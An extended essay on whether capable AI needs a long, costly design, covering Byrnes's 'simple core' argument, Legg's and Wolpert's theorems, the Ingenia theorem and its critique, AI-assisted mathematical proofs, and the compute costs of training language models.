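Colonies of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* spread towards oxygen without using an oxygen sensor, which shows what a compact design can look like. When the cells are starving, they stay joined in long threads that tangle together. The cells twist as they grow, and because the ends of each thread are stuck in the tangle, the twisting pushes the thread's middle outwards in a loop. Loops that reach more oxygen grow faster, so the colony spreads in that direction. An engineer who wanted a colony of tiny robots to move towards oxygen might instead put sensors all over each robot, compare the readings, and switch on propellers on the side with less oxygen.

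Arithmetic shows why such a mechanism might be hard to invent. Blind search could need up to 10^301 trials to find a 1,000-bit design that does nothing useful until every bit is right. It would need only about 200,000 to find a 2,000-bit design made of 200 ten-bit parts that can each be tested separately, even though that description is twice as long. Engineers favour modular designs for much the same reason, since they can work on one part without disturbing the rest.

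The essay probably overstates how bad people are at compact design. Readers pointed to the wax motor that locks a washing machine, and to *.kkrieger*, a three-dimensional shooting game with sound and detailed scenery that fits into less than 100 kilobytes. The essay's author conceded the point about simple mechanisms. Programmers seldom try to write programs as compact as *.kkrieger* because storage is cheap. Evolution must also have reached the bacterium's trick through forms that already worked, rather than all at once. But an engineer who starts from something other than a bacterium may have no such path to follow. If the brain's way of learning is a tangle like the bacterium's trick, the easiest machine intelligence to find could have a much longer description than the brain.

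### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes thinks the search could end much sooner, though the prospect alarms him. He believes language models lack his "simple(ish) core" and make up for it with huge amounts of computation and engineering. He takes the human brain as proof that such a core is possible. He thinks nearly all of the cortex runs one learning method. Even if it doesn't, he argues, the small genome and the short time since our line split from the chimpanzees' leave little room for a complicated design. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, for which nothing on the African savannah had prepared them. They can also learn to work in a new industry or steer an unfamiliar robot without anyone redesigning their brains.

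Byrnes guesses that a system built on the same principles could reach human level, from a random start, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. His example, GPT-4, needed about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10^22. A single gaming card might take many months to do that much, but Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, the chips that many AI companies have used for training, and to finish in a couple of weeks. That is roughly consistent with his figure, since an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and ten of them running at full speed for two weeks would perform 1.2 × 10^22.

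Byrnes's estimate of zero to thirty person-years covers only the work from when the new approach first looks like a step towards general intelligence until it reaches superintelligence, which he describes as figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says that *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. He thinks closing the gap would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run. He put the arrival of the new approach at "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

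Byrnes gives three reasons why the last part should be so short. First, language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives little help beyond what people already know. A system that had to work everything out for itself would be unimpressive for a long time, and whatever finally brought it to human level should carry it further. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to become far better than any human. Second, a machine with the brain's method could immediately use advantages that people lack, such as more neurons, higher speed and exact copies of itself. Third, he can't think of an obstacle that would keep a system already doing impressive work below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

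### Objections to a sudden discovery

Byrnes responds to the objection that someone would already have found a design so simple and valuable. He admits that sudden, profitable breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare. But he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and notes that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He thought that even billions of dollars might not have produced a proof, and that the missing proof might still be elegant.

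These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea, but they don't show that this one exists. Byrnes relies on the cortex as evidence that it does, but the cortex shows only that some learning system of limited length works. That system might be a tangle like the bacterium's, with no simple principle to discover.

A critic in the discussion below the essay focused on the last part of the research and argued that people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. The first systems of the new kind would probably be inefficient, so a well-funded company would get them working on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make progress more gradual by combining early versions with language models or training them partly on human text. The critic added that a 30-page guide could explain the core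 of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to get from that core to the models of 2025.

The AlphaZero comparison also supports Byrnes less than it first appears to. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. But the critic estimates that reaching a level far above any person takes 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching that of a skilled amateur. Earlier Go and chess programs also spent many years within the human range.

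Another reader pointed out that evolution makes only small changes, so the brain's method must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly, and replies that they won't impress anyone because language models will already do everything those versions can do. A further reader added that someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors improved it gradually. This is a fair reply, but it means that the thirty person-years leave out all the work on the unimpressive versions, which is most of the search.

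In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes also rejected the argument that a new approach must improve slowly because language models did. He finds it somewhat misleading to say that a long series of algorithmic improvements made them vastly more efficient. To the extent that this is true, he attributes the improvements to language models' dependence on data and computation, which he thinks brain-like systems wouldn't share. Earlier that year, he had said that language models could do more than he would have guessed. But he still expected them to be unable to keep building new concepts on other new concepts for years. He doubted that millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years without new training data, would invent science as people did.

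### What happens when AI does the searching?

AI systems have begun to search for algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, runs each new version, scores it automatically, and builds on the best. In May 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for such matrices, known since 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for one component of the software that trains Gemini, which cut the models' training time by 1%.

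The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work in so many areas. But these are small improvements on problems where a computer can score every attempt, and none is a new way of learning.

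The Riemann hypothesis was a much harder test. It holds that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of these points proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had found with Claude in about six weeks, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community confirmed the next day that the proof was correct, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). It was the second prize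 problem AI had solved in three months. In September, an OpenAI model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down, a result covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

Byrnes was right that many talented people can compete for a large prize and still fail to find something that exists. The proof gives less support to his hope for elegance, since it fills about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it. A shorter proof may still turn up. A proof of the hypothesis was always simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program could list every possible Lean file in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first valid proof. That program would never finish in practice, so the six weeks of guided search were far more useful.

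The proof also counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research tools in the same class as search engines and programming software. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) notes that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He says the model far surpassed him in the final stages. Claude had learned from centuries of human mathematics and had a person to direct it, so this isn't the sealed box. But a model that can produce 17 million lines of valid new argument can evidently build extensively on its own results.

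If systems this capable start researching learning methods, person-years become a poor measure of the remaining research, and the systems could find a simple core sooner than Byrnes expected. If they fail to find one, that would also be better evidence that none exists than the failures of human researchers have been. Byrnes has said he isn't sure it matters whether people or language models make the discovery, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards.

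Learning methods are harder to search for than proofs, however, because Lean can check each small step of a proof separately, often in seconds, while a new learning method has to be trained before anyone knows how well it works. Suppose a full test takes ten H100s for two weeks, as Byrnes expects. A company with 100,000 of these chips could run 10,000 tests at a time, or about 260,000 a year. That is enough to find only about 18 bits of a design by blind search. The rest would have to come from ideas, hints from the brain and the scores of partly successful versions. If Byrnes is right that early versions look useless until the design is almost complete, those scores will do little to guide an automated search. If his critics are right that early versions already do something useful, the search will be easier, but other people will also be able to notice the new approach before it is complete.

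## Do any theorems show that intelligence must be complex or costly?

Nobody has found the simple core that Byrnes expects, possibly because it can't exist. Several researchers have tried to prove claims of this kind, some about the length of a general learner and others about how much work learning would take.

### Short to define, impossible to run

Theorists have had a short description of an ideal learner since the 1960s. Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit of a sequence by taking a weighted vote among all the programs that could have produced the digits so far. A program of l bits gets a weight of 2^−l. The ideal learner that could make up for a missing genome within about 1.3 billion words works this way. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from predicting to acting. It weighs every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, then chooses the action with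 the highest expected total reward.

Both definitions fit on a page, but no computer can compute them exactly, because it can't always determine which programs will run forever without producing another digit. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a program that a computer can actually run could be equally short and general.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave his predictors unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor reads the first digits of an endless binary sequence and always answers with a guess at the next one. It learns the sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits, then

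K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a program that runs p and always outputs the opposite of its guess, so p is wrong about every digit. This program is only slightly longer than p, since it adds just a short instruction to reverse the guesses. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the program can output whichever digit p assigns the lower probability. Solomonoff induction avoids this failure only because no program can run it and reverse its guesses.

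The limit is nearly exact, since a predictor of about n + 2 log2 n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one whose output matches the digits so far. It must contain the number of these programs that produce digits forever, so that it can stop waiting for the others. That number takes about n bits to write down, and no general method can compute it. Legg's proof therefore shows that the predictor exists, but not how to build it.

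A second theorem shows that, for large n, no proof can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. Apart from a fixed part, the program would only have to contain the number n, which takes about log2 n bits. But the predictor must have a complexity of about n bits or more, and a short program can't print something that complex. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems of proof, and concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

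### Do real environments need such a general learner?

If a brain is a computable process, Legg's theorem applies to it too, and some fairly short program would output a sequence that differs from every prediction a particular person makes. People manage well even though they can't learn that sequence.

A result in Legg's own paper greatly weakens the case that intelligence must be complex. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the 300th digit, this allows about 10^90 steps, far more than any computer could perform. The sequences that require a long predictor therefore could never be generated in practice. The second theorem isn't an obstacle either, since Legg proved that this short predictor works.

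The short predictor is too slow to use. To guess the 301st digit, it would run about 2^301 programs for 2^301 steps each, a total of about 10^181 steps. A predictor that answers within a second can again be defeated by a program that reverses its guesses, because that program also needs only about a second per digit. Legg points out that the theorem still holds when the measure of complexity includes computing time.

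So no practical predictor can learn every sequence that is short to describe and quick to compute. Good encryption is an everyday example, since nobody without the key can predict the next digit. But weather, grammar and falling objects don't change to make a particular learner's predictions wrong. An opponent in a game may try to do this, but seldom has a copy of the player's program. The theorem rules out a short learner that succeeds everywhere, but matching a human requires much less than that.

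### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems concern average performance over all problems instead of performance on the worst one. In a version David Wolpert published in 1996, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen examples right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. Suppose there are eight objects and a learner knows the labels of six. The other two can be labeled in four ways, each equally common among all possible problems. Whatever the learner guesses, it will get one of the two right on average, so a learner that predicts patterns will continue does no better than one that predicts they will break.

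Researchers often cite these theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. If so, general intelligence would have to be a large collection of separate methods, much as Minsky thought.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that an average over all possible problems is almost entirely an average over patternless ones. They prove a version of the theorem that makes this explicit. Give n examples random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, anyone who uses a classifier p to record the labels will need an average of at least

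log2 C − (K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + log2(1/δ) + c)/n

bits per label. For a million random labels from ten classes, a classifier of 100,000 bits can save only about 0.1 of the 3.3 bits that each label takes. The reason is that a good classifier is also a way to compress the labels, and random labels almost never compress.

Real labels can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on collections of photographs and on tables of data, then added up the bits needed for the compressed network, its code and the corrections to its mistakes. For most of the collections, the total was well below the size of a plain list of the labels.

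The researchers also tested whether a single preference for simplicity can work for very different problems. They took tables on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages, turned each row into a small picture, and gave the pictures to networks designed for photographs. The networks performed well even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection. A guarantee calculated from the size of the compressed network came close to the measured error, so a preference for simple solutions explains most of the networks' success.

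Goldblum and colleagues found the same preference for simplicity in language models. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and this preference was stronger in its larger versions. Training probably accounts for part of this, since *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes evidence that models can learn a preference for simplicity from data. But GPT-2 models with random parameters, which had seen no data, also tended to produce simple sequences, so some of the useful bias must come from the network's structure. A network's structure can have a very short description. Goldblum and colleagues mention an image-recognition model, close to the best of its time, whose code fits into 280 characters, not counting the software library it uses.

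Choosing the right structure for a problem doesn't require much information either. If a developer tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the best, the choice contains only 27 bits of information. By the formula that Goldblum and colleagues use, there is a 99% probability that the chosen model's accuracy on new examples will be within 2.4 percentage points of its accuracy on those 20,000. (They give a looser figure of 3.4.) They call the procedure impractical because the developer would first have to train all 100 million models.

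Philosophers still disagree about whether learning theory justifies a preference for simple explanations. Daniel Herrmann has argued that equally efficient "Anti-Occam" methods could favour the most complex ones. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) answer that he leaves out parts of the definition that make such methods impossible. The reply to the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't depend on who is right, because it relies only on the observation that the data people care about are compressible.

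These results remove an argument for complexity, but they don't show that one short learner is enough for everything people do. Goldblum and colleagues note that the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, performs a limited amount of computation for each input. It therefore can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well, and it has trouble with problems that require applying a rule repeatedly to its own results.

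### Raj's built-in concepts

In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012), an engineer at Cisco Systems, argues that no efficient universal learning algorithm exists for agents that have to explore an unknown world without a teacher. This conclusion resembles the popular reading of the no free lunch theorems. On Raj's account, to learn a set of goals efficiently, an agent must start with suitable "Microconcepts", pieces of information about its environment that only evolution or blind search can supply. More goals generally require more Microconcepts, so a more capable agent needs a longer description from the start. Raj also takes this as an argument against the idea that AI systems could rapidly design ever more powerful successors.

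Raj states these principles as hypotheses and doesn't prove them, but does calculate what they would imply. Suppose the starting design takes C bits, evolution must find R correct bits at a time, and testing a finished agent takes T years. Testing all 2^R possibilities at every step then takes about

½ × 2^R × (C/R) × T

years in total. The ½ is there because Raj assumes that simpler agents take less time to test. With 400 million bits, 30 bits per step and 25 years to test an agent that learns as much as a young adult, this comes to roughly 1.7 × 10^17 years. A billion agents living at the same time would need about 170 million years.

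The figure is very sensitive to the assumed step size of 30 bits, for which Raj offers no biological evidence. Steps of 10 bits would reduce the total testing by a factor of about 350,000. Most of the 170 million years comes from taking 13 million steps one after another, with an average wait of 12.5 years for each. Raj acknowledges that the calculation assumes asexual reproduction; sexual species can make many improvements at once.

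The thesis itself is also questionable, because Raj counts the time and energy an agent spends exploring but doesn't limit how many computing steps it can fit into them. A short program could therefore test a huge number of possible explanations against each observation, as Solomonoff induction does, and learn to predict its surroundings without any Microconcepts. Thinking still wouldn't help it open a combination lock, where the only way to find the code is to try the combinations. So Raj's claim is plausible for worlds full of such locks, but in worlds where observations provide many clues, it is plausible only if computation is limited.

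Raj excludes learners that receive information about the world from outside, so language models trained on trillions of words don't settle the matter.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that nobody can build human-like intelligence by training on human behaviour, because the work required is astronomical. They call their proof the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

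In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n binary digits and a behaviour is another string. Of the set B of all possible behaviours, only those in a smaller set B_s are human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and must find a program A of at most K bits such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The program only has to do slightly better than choosing behaviours at random, and the method only has to find such a program with some small probability δ(n). The margin over chance and δ(n) may both shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. If both are 1/n and situations are 1,000 digits long, the method only has to succeed once in a thousand attempts, with a program that beats chance by a tenth of a percentage point. According to the theorem, no method can reliably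 meet even this standard in time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw pairs (x, y), where y is a single binary digit, and must work out which of two cases holds, knowing that one of them does. Either an efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The two cases are very different, but van Rooij and colleagues rely on a proof by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that problems of this kind are NP-hard. That means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

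Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the pairs, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and test the program it produces on new pairs. After enough repetitions, the best program would beat chance if a perfect one existed. Otherwise it could not. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" that gets exponentially many situations wrong, however impressive it seems. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that building a mind from separately learned parts would not get around the problem, because a quick way to make and combine the parts would be a quick way to make the whole.

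### Whose data?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the theorem does not establish this conclusion, because D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including the artificial pairs of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those pairs, and then the contradiction would not arise.

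The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that some short, efficient program could predict. Computer scientists had known essentially this since the 1980s. Guerzhoy shows that it implies little about any particular task by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same mathematics would then "prove" that no practical method can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

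This objection seems to defeat the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues say their idealised conditions make the real problem at least as hard as the formal one. Perfect data do make the formal task easier, but requiring a method to work for every distribution makes it much harder. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically, argue that this particular distribution is hard to learn, and show that no learner has built-in preferences that happen to suit it. Children evidently have such preferences, since they learn to behave like people within a few years.

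Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms, including encryption, with pen and paper, which would make some human behaviour impossible to learn from examples. But no other person could predict a message encrypted with a secret key either, so a machine's inability to do so is hardly a shortcoming. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite of the theorem's main claim, and accepts that human behaviour might still be too hard to learn.

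Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), also by Guerzhoy, adds an argument from evolution. If no practical process could produce beings with human-level language, then our existence must be either an exponentially unlikely accident or a sign that supposedly hard problems have fast solutions. This argument is weaker than the first. Hardness results describe how work grows as problems get larger, while human evolution is a single case of fixed size. And because of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe, we couldn't tell from our own existence how unlikely the accident was.

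### What capable models can test

No AI model could refute the Ingenia theorem itself, because a model can succeed on one kind of data even if no method succeeds on all kinds. A familiar parallel in computer science is satisfiability, the problem of finding yes-or-no values that make a logical formula true. It is a standard NP-hard problem, yet programs called SAT solvers do well on some kinds of formula. Guerzhoy notes in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive* that nobody has a formal account of what makes a good SAT solver.

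Language models can, however, be used to test what van Rooij and colleagues infer about human behaviour. Predicting text is a case of their problem in which the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote. Language models choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens and do far better than chance. Even GPT-BERT, trained on about as many words as a child hears, usually gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart.

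Van Rooij and colleagues expect such successes to disappear when situations become complex and tests become rigorous. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a computer verified step by step, is hard to reconcile with this, at least for reasoning and problem-solving.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible because minds and their surroundings are complex systems that we can't model accurately. They discount rising test scores, which they attribute partly to test questions in the training data, badly made tests and developers who aim at the tests. These are real problems, as the experiments with Qwen2.5 showed, but no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their main argument also requires more than a capable machine needs, because a system can do a mathematician's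 work without being an accurate model of the mathematician.

For the same reason, the proof doesn't show that Claude behaves like a person. A model can surpass people at mathematics and still make mistakes elsewhere that no person would make, so van Rooij and colleagues may be right that current systems are poor models of the human mind. A model's success also doesn't show that learning took little computation. Complexity theorists call a task tractable if the computation it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, and a tractable task can still take as much computation as training GPT-4 did.

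## What have capable AI systems cost to build so far?

None of these theorems rules out a learner that is short to describe and affordable to train. Developers have built systems that do expert work, so their spending is a more direct test of whether intelligence is cheap to build. The basic learning method fits in a few pages, but a leading company spends billions of dollars a year researching, training and running its models.

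### Two hundred lines of code

In February 2026, Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete program that trains and runs a small GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. It has 200 lines of Python and uses no outside machine-learning library. At about 45 characters a line, that is 9 kilobytes, roughly a nine-thousandth of the size of our functional DNA.

The program learns from a list of 32,033 first names. For each name, it uses a tiny transformer to predict each letter from the ones before, calculates the gradient of the error, and adjusts 4,192 parameters. At first it does no better than guessing at random among 27 symbols (26 letters and an end-of-name marker), which gives an error of log2(27) ≈ 4.75 bits per symbol. After 1,000 names the error has fallen to about 3.4 bits, and the program can invent names such as "kamon" and "vialan". This takes about a minute on a laptop.

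Commercial models use trillions of tokens of filtered text, thousands of chips running for months, and several further stages of training. Karpathy lists these additions and says none of them changes the core algorithm. His earlier nanoGPT can train medium-sized models with about 600 lines of code (Willison 2023, *2nd January 2023*). But it relies on PyTorch, a library of well over a million lines that calculates the gradients and runs the arithmetic on graphics chips. The leading companies don't publish the code they use to train and serve their best models.

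Karpathy writes at the top of his program, "Everything else is just efficiency." His one-minute run takes about 2 × 10^8 operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26. At the pace of Karpathy's program on a laptop, that would take about five trillion years. The long code needed for efficiency makes it possible in practice to train a capable model, even if it adds nothing to the algorithm.

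### Code, data and seed

Anyone with the code, the data and the random seed can repeat a training run and get the same parameters. So

K(model) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c.

As before, c covers the interpreter. A large training run may not repeat exactly, because thousands of chips can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. As with accidents of brain development, a description of the model's abilities can leave out these differences.

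Karpathy's program fixes the seed at 42 and uses only the first 1,000 names after shuffling, which take up about 7 kilobytes. The code and those names are therefore enough to reproduce the trained parameters, and together they take up 16 kilobytes. Listing the 4,192 parameters directly, as 64-bit numbers, takes about twice as much, 34 kilobytes. But rounding each parameter to 8 bits would shorten the list to about 4 kilobytes, probably with little harm. Each of these sizes is an upper limit on the length of the model's shortest description, so the smallest gives the best estimate.

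A large model's parameters take up much less space than its training data. Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, has published the parameters, training data and code for Olmo 3. The 7-billion-parameter version learned from about 6 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, the data come to 1.8 × 10^13 bits, or about 2,250 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the parameters compress to 11 gigabytes, so the training code and data together are a description of the model about 200 times as long as the compressed parameters.

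A large language model therefore has a short recipe only if the training text is already available. The code and random seed are then enough to reproduce the model, and they might take up kilobytes or megabytes. Without the text, the shortest known description of Olmo 3 7B runs to gigabytes. The claim that modern AI is "a few thousand lines of code" is about conditional complexity, as is the claim that a few kilobytes separate us from chimpanzees.

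### The bill for training and running

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023.

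By Cotra's central guess, Grok 4's training took as much computation as 200 human lifetimes. Her estimate for evolution is about 2 × 10^14 times as much. Developers built a model that can write programs and solve hard mathematics problems without repeating anything like evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect doesn't weaken this evidence, because we could still have been here to observe the result if the developers had failed.

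Running these models takes far more hardware than any single training run suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips, and five leading developers together were using the equivalent of about 6 million. At a third of full speed, OpenAI's chips could have repeated Grok 4's training in about ten days.

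About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and half to serving roughly a billion users. Its chips and their data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of the year, so serving users took about one watt per person. A human brain uses about 20 watts. This comparison makes the machines look more efficient than they are, since most users ask only a few questions a day, but it shows how little power per user a company needs to share a model it has already trained. Copies of the model don't have to be trained again, whereas every person has to learn individually.

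Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed so far, because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down into $2.38 billion for serving customers, at most $640 million for free use, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so serving customers cost about 15% of revenue.

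The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the same prospectus, as cited in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is nearly ninety times Turing's sixty programmers, though many of the employees sell the product or keep it running rather than do research.

### Most of the research budget goes on looking

The $5.93 billion includes experiments that led nowhere, so it doesn't measure the cost of training Anthropic's models alone. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separated final training runs from other research and development computing at three other companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs that produced its released models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each reported a year of spending. MiniMax spent $141 million,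 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says companies do this because they want to know that their method is right before they use it in a large training run. The same article reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals, and that some people blame a weaker training method.

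| System or company | Stating | Finding | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 16 KB with its data | Decades of earlier research | 2 × 10^8 operations | 8,000 operations per letter |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11 GB | Not known | 2.5 × 10^23 operations | 1.4 × 10^10 operations per token |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Not published | About $4.5 billion | About $0.5 billion | Less than finding and training together |
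| MiniMax, one year to September 2025 | Not calculated | $109 million | $32 million | Not calculated |
| Z.ai, one year to June 2025 | Not calculated | $189 million | $27 million | Not calculated |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Not published | At least $5.9 billion, including training and internal use | Included under finding | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free use |

The dollar figures for finding and training cover computing but not salaries. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the search may account for a smaller share of the arithmetic operations than of the spending.

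If the search accounts for most of the cost, a company that can copy the result should pay much less. It can read published papers, study a rival's model or train on that model's answers. Denain and Wu expected companies that do this to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

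The first row of the table is the clearest case of a copy that took far less work than the original. Karpathy's 200 lines contain backpropagation, which researchers made popular in the 1980s, a 2014 method of adjusting parameters, and the transformer, from 2017. Many thousands of people worked on neural networks between the 1980s and 2017, mostly on ideas that nobody uses now. Even cutting the finished design down to its essentials took Karpathy several earlier projects and what he calls a decade-long obsession.

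### Good ideas that only pay off at scale

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compared more than 200 published models and found that the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. The transformer accounted for a factor of seven. Since these factors multiply, its share of the total is log(7)/log(20,000), or about 20%. By this measure, most of the progress came from a long series of other improvements.

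Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gains by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. The separate reductions, including the one from the move to transformers, multiplied to 21.7, but they overlapped, so the combined reduction was only a factor of 7.9. Adding rough published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

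The missing factor seems to depend on size. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before 2017. To reach a modest score, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. If the trend continues up to the budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, the gap widens to a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6, so the total is

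352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The first two factors account for 88% of this on the same logarithmic scale. The estimate would still have to be about 6.5 times larger to match the earlier one, and it depends on extending a trend far beyond the models the researchers trained. They also point out that a more carefully tuned LSTM might have done better, since few people have tried to train large ones. The direct measurements show only that the transformer's advantage grew across the range the researchers tested.

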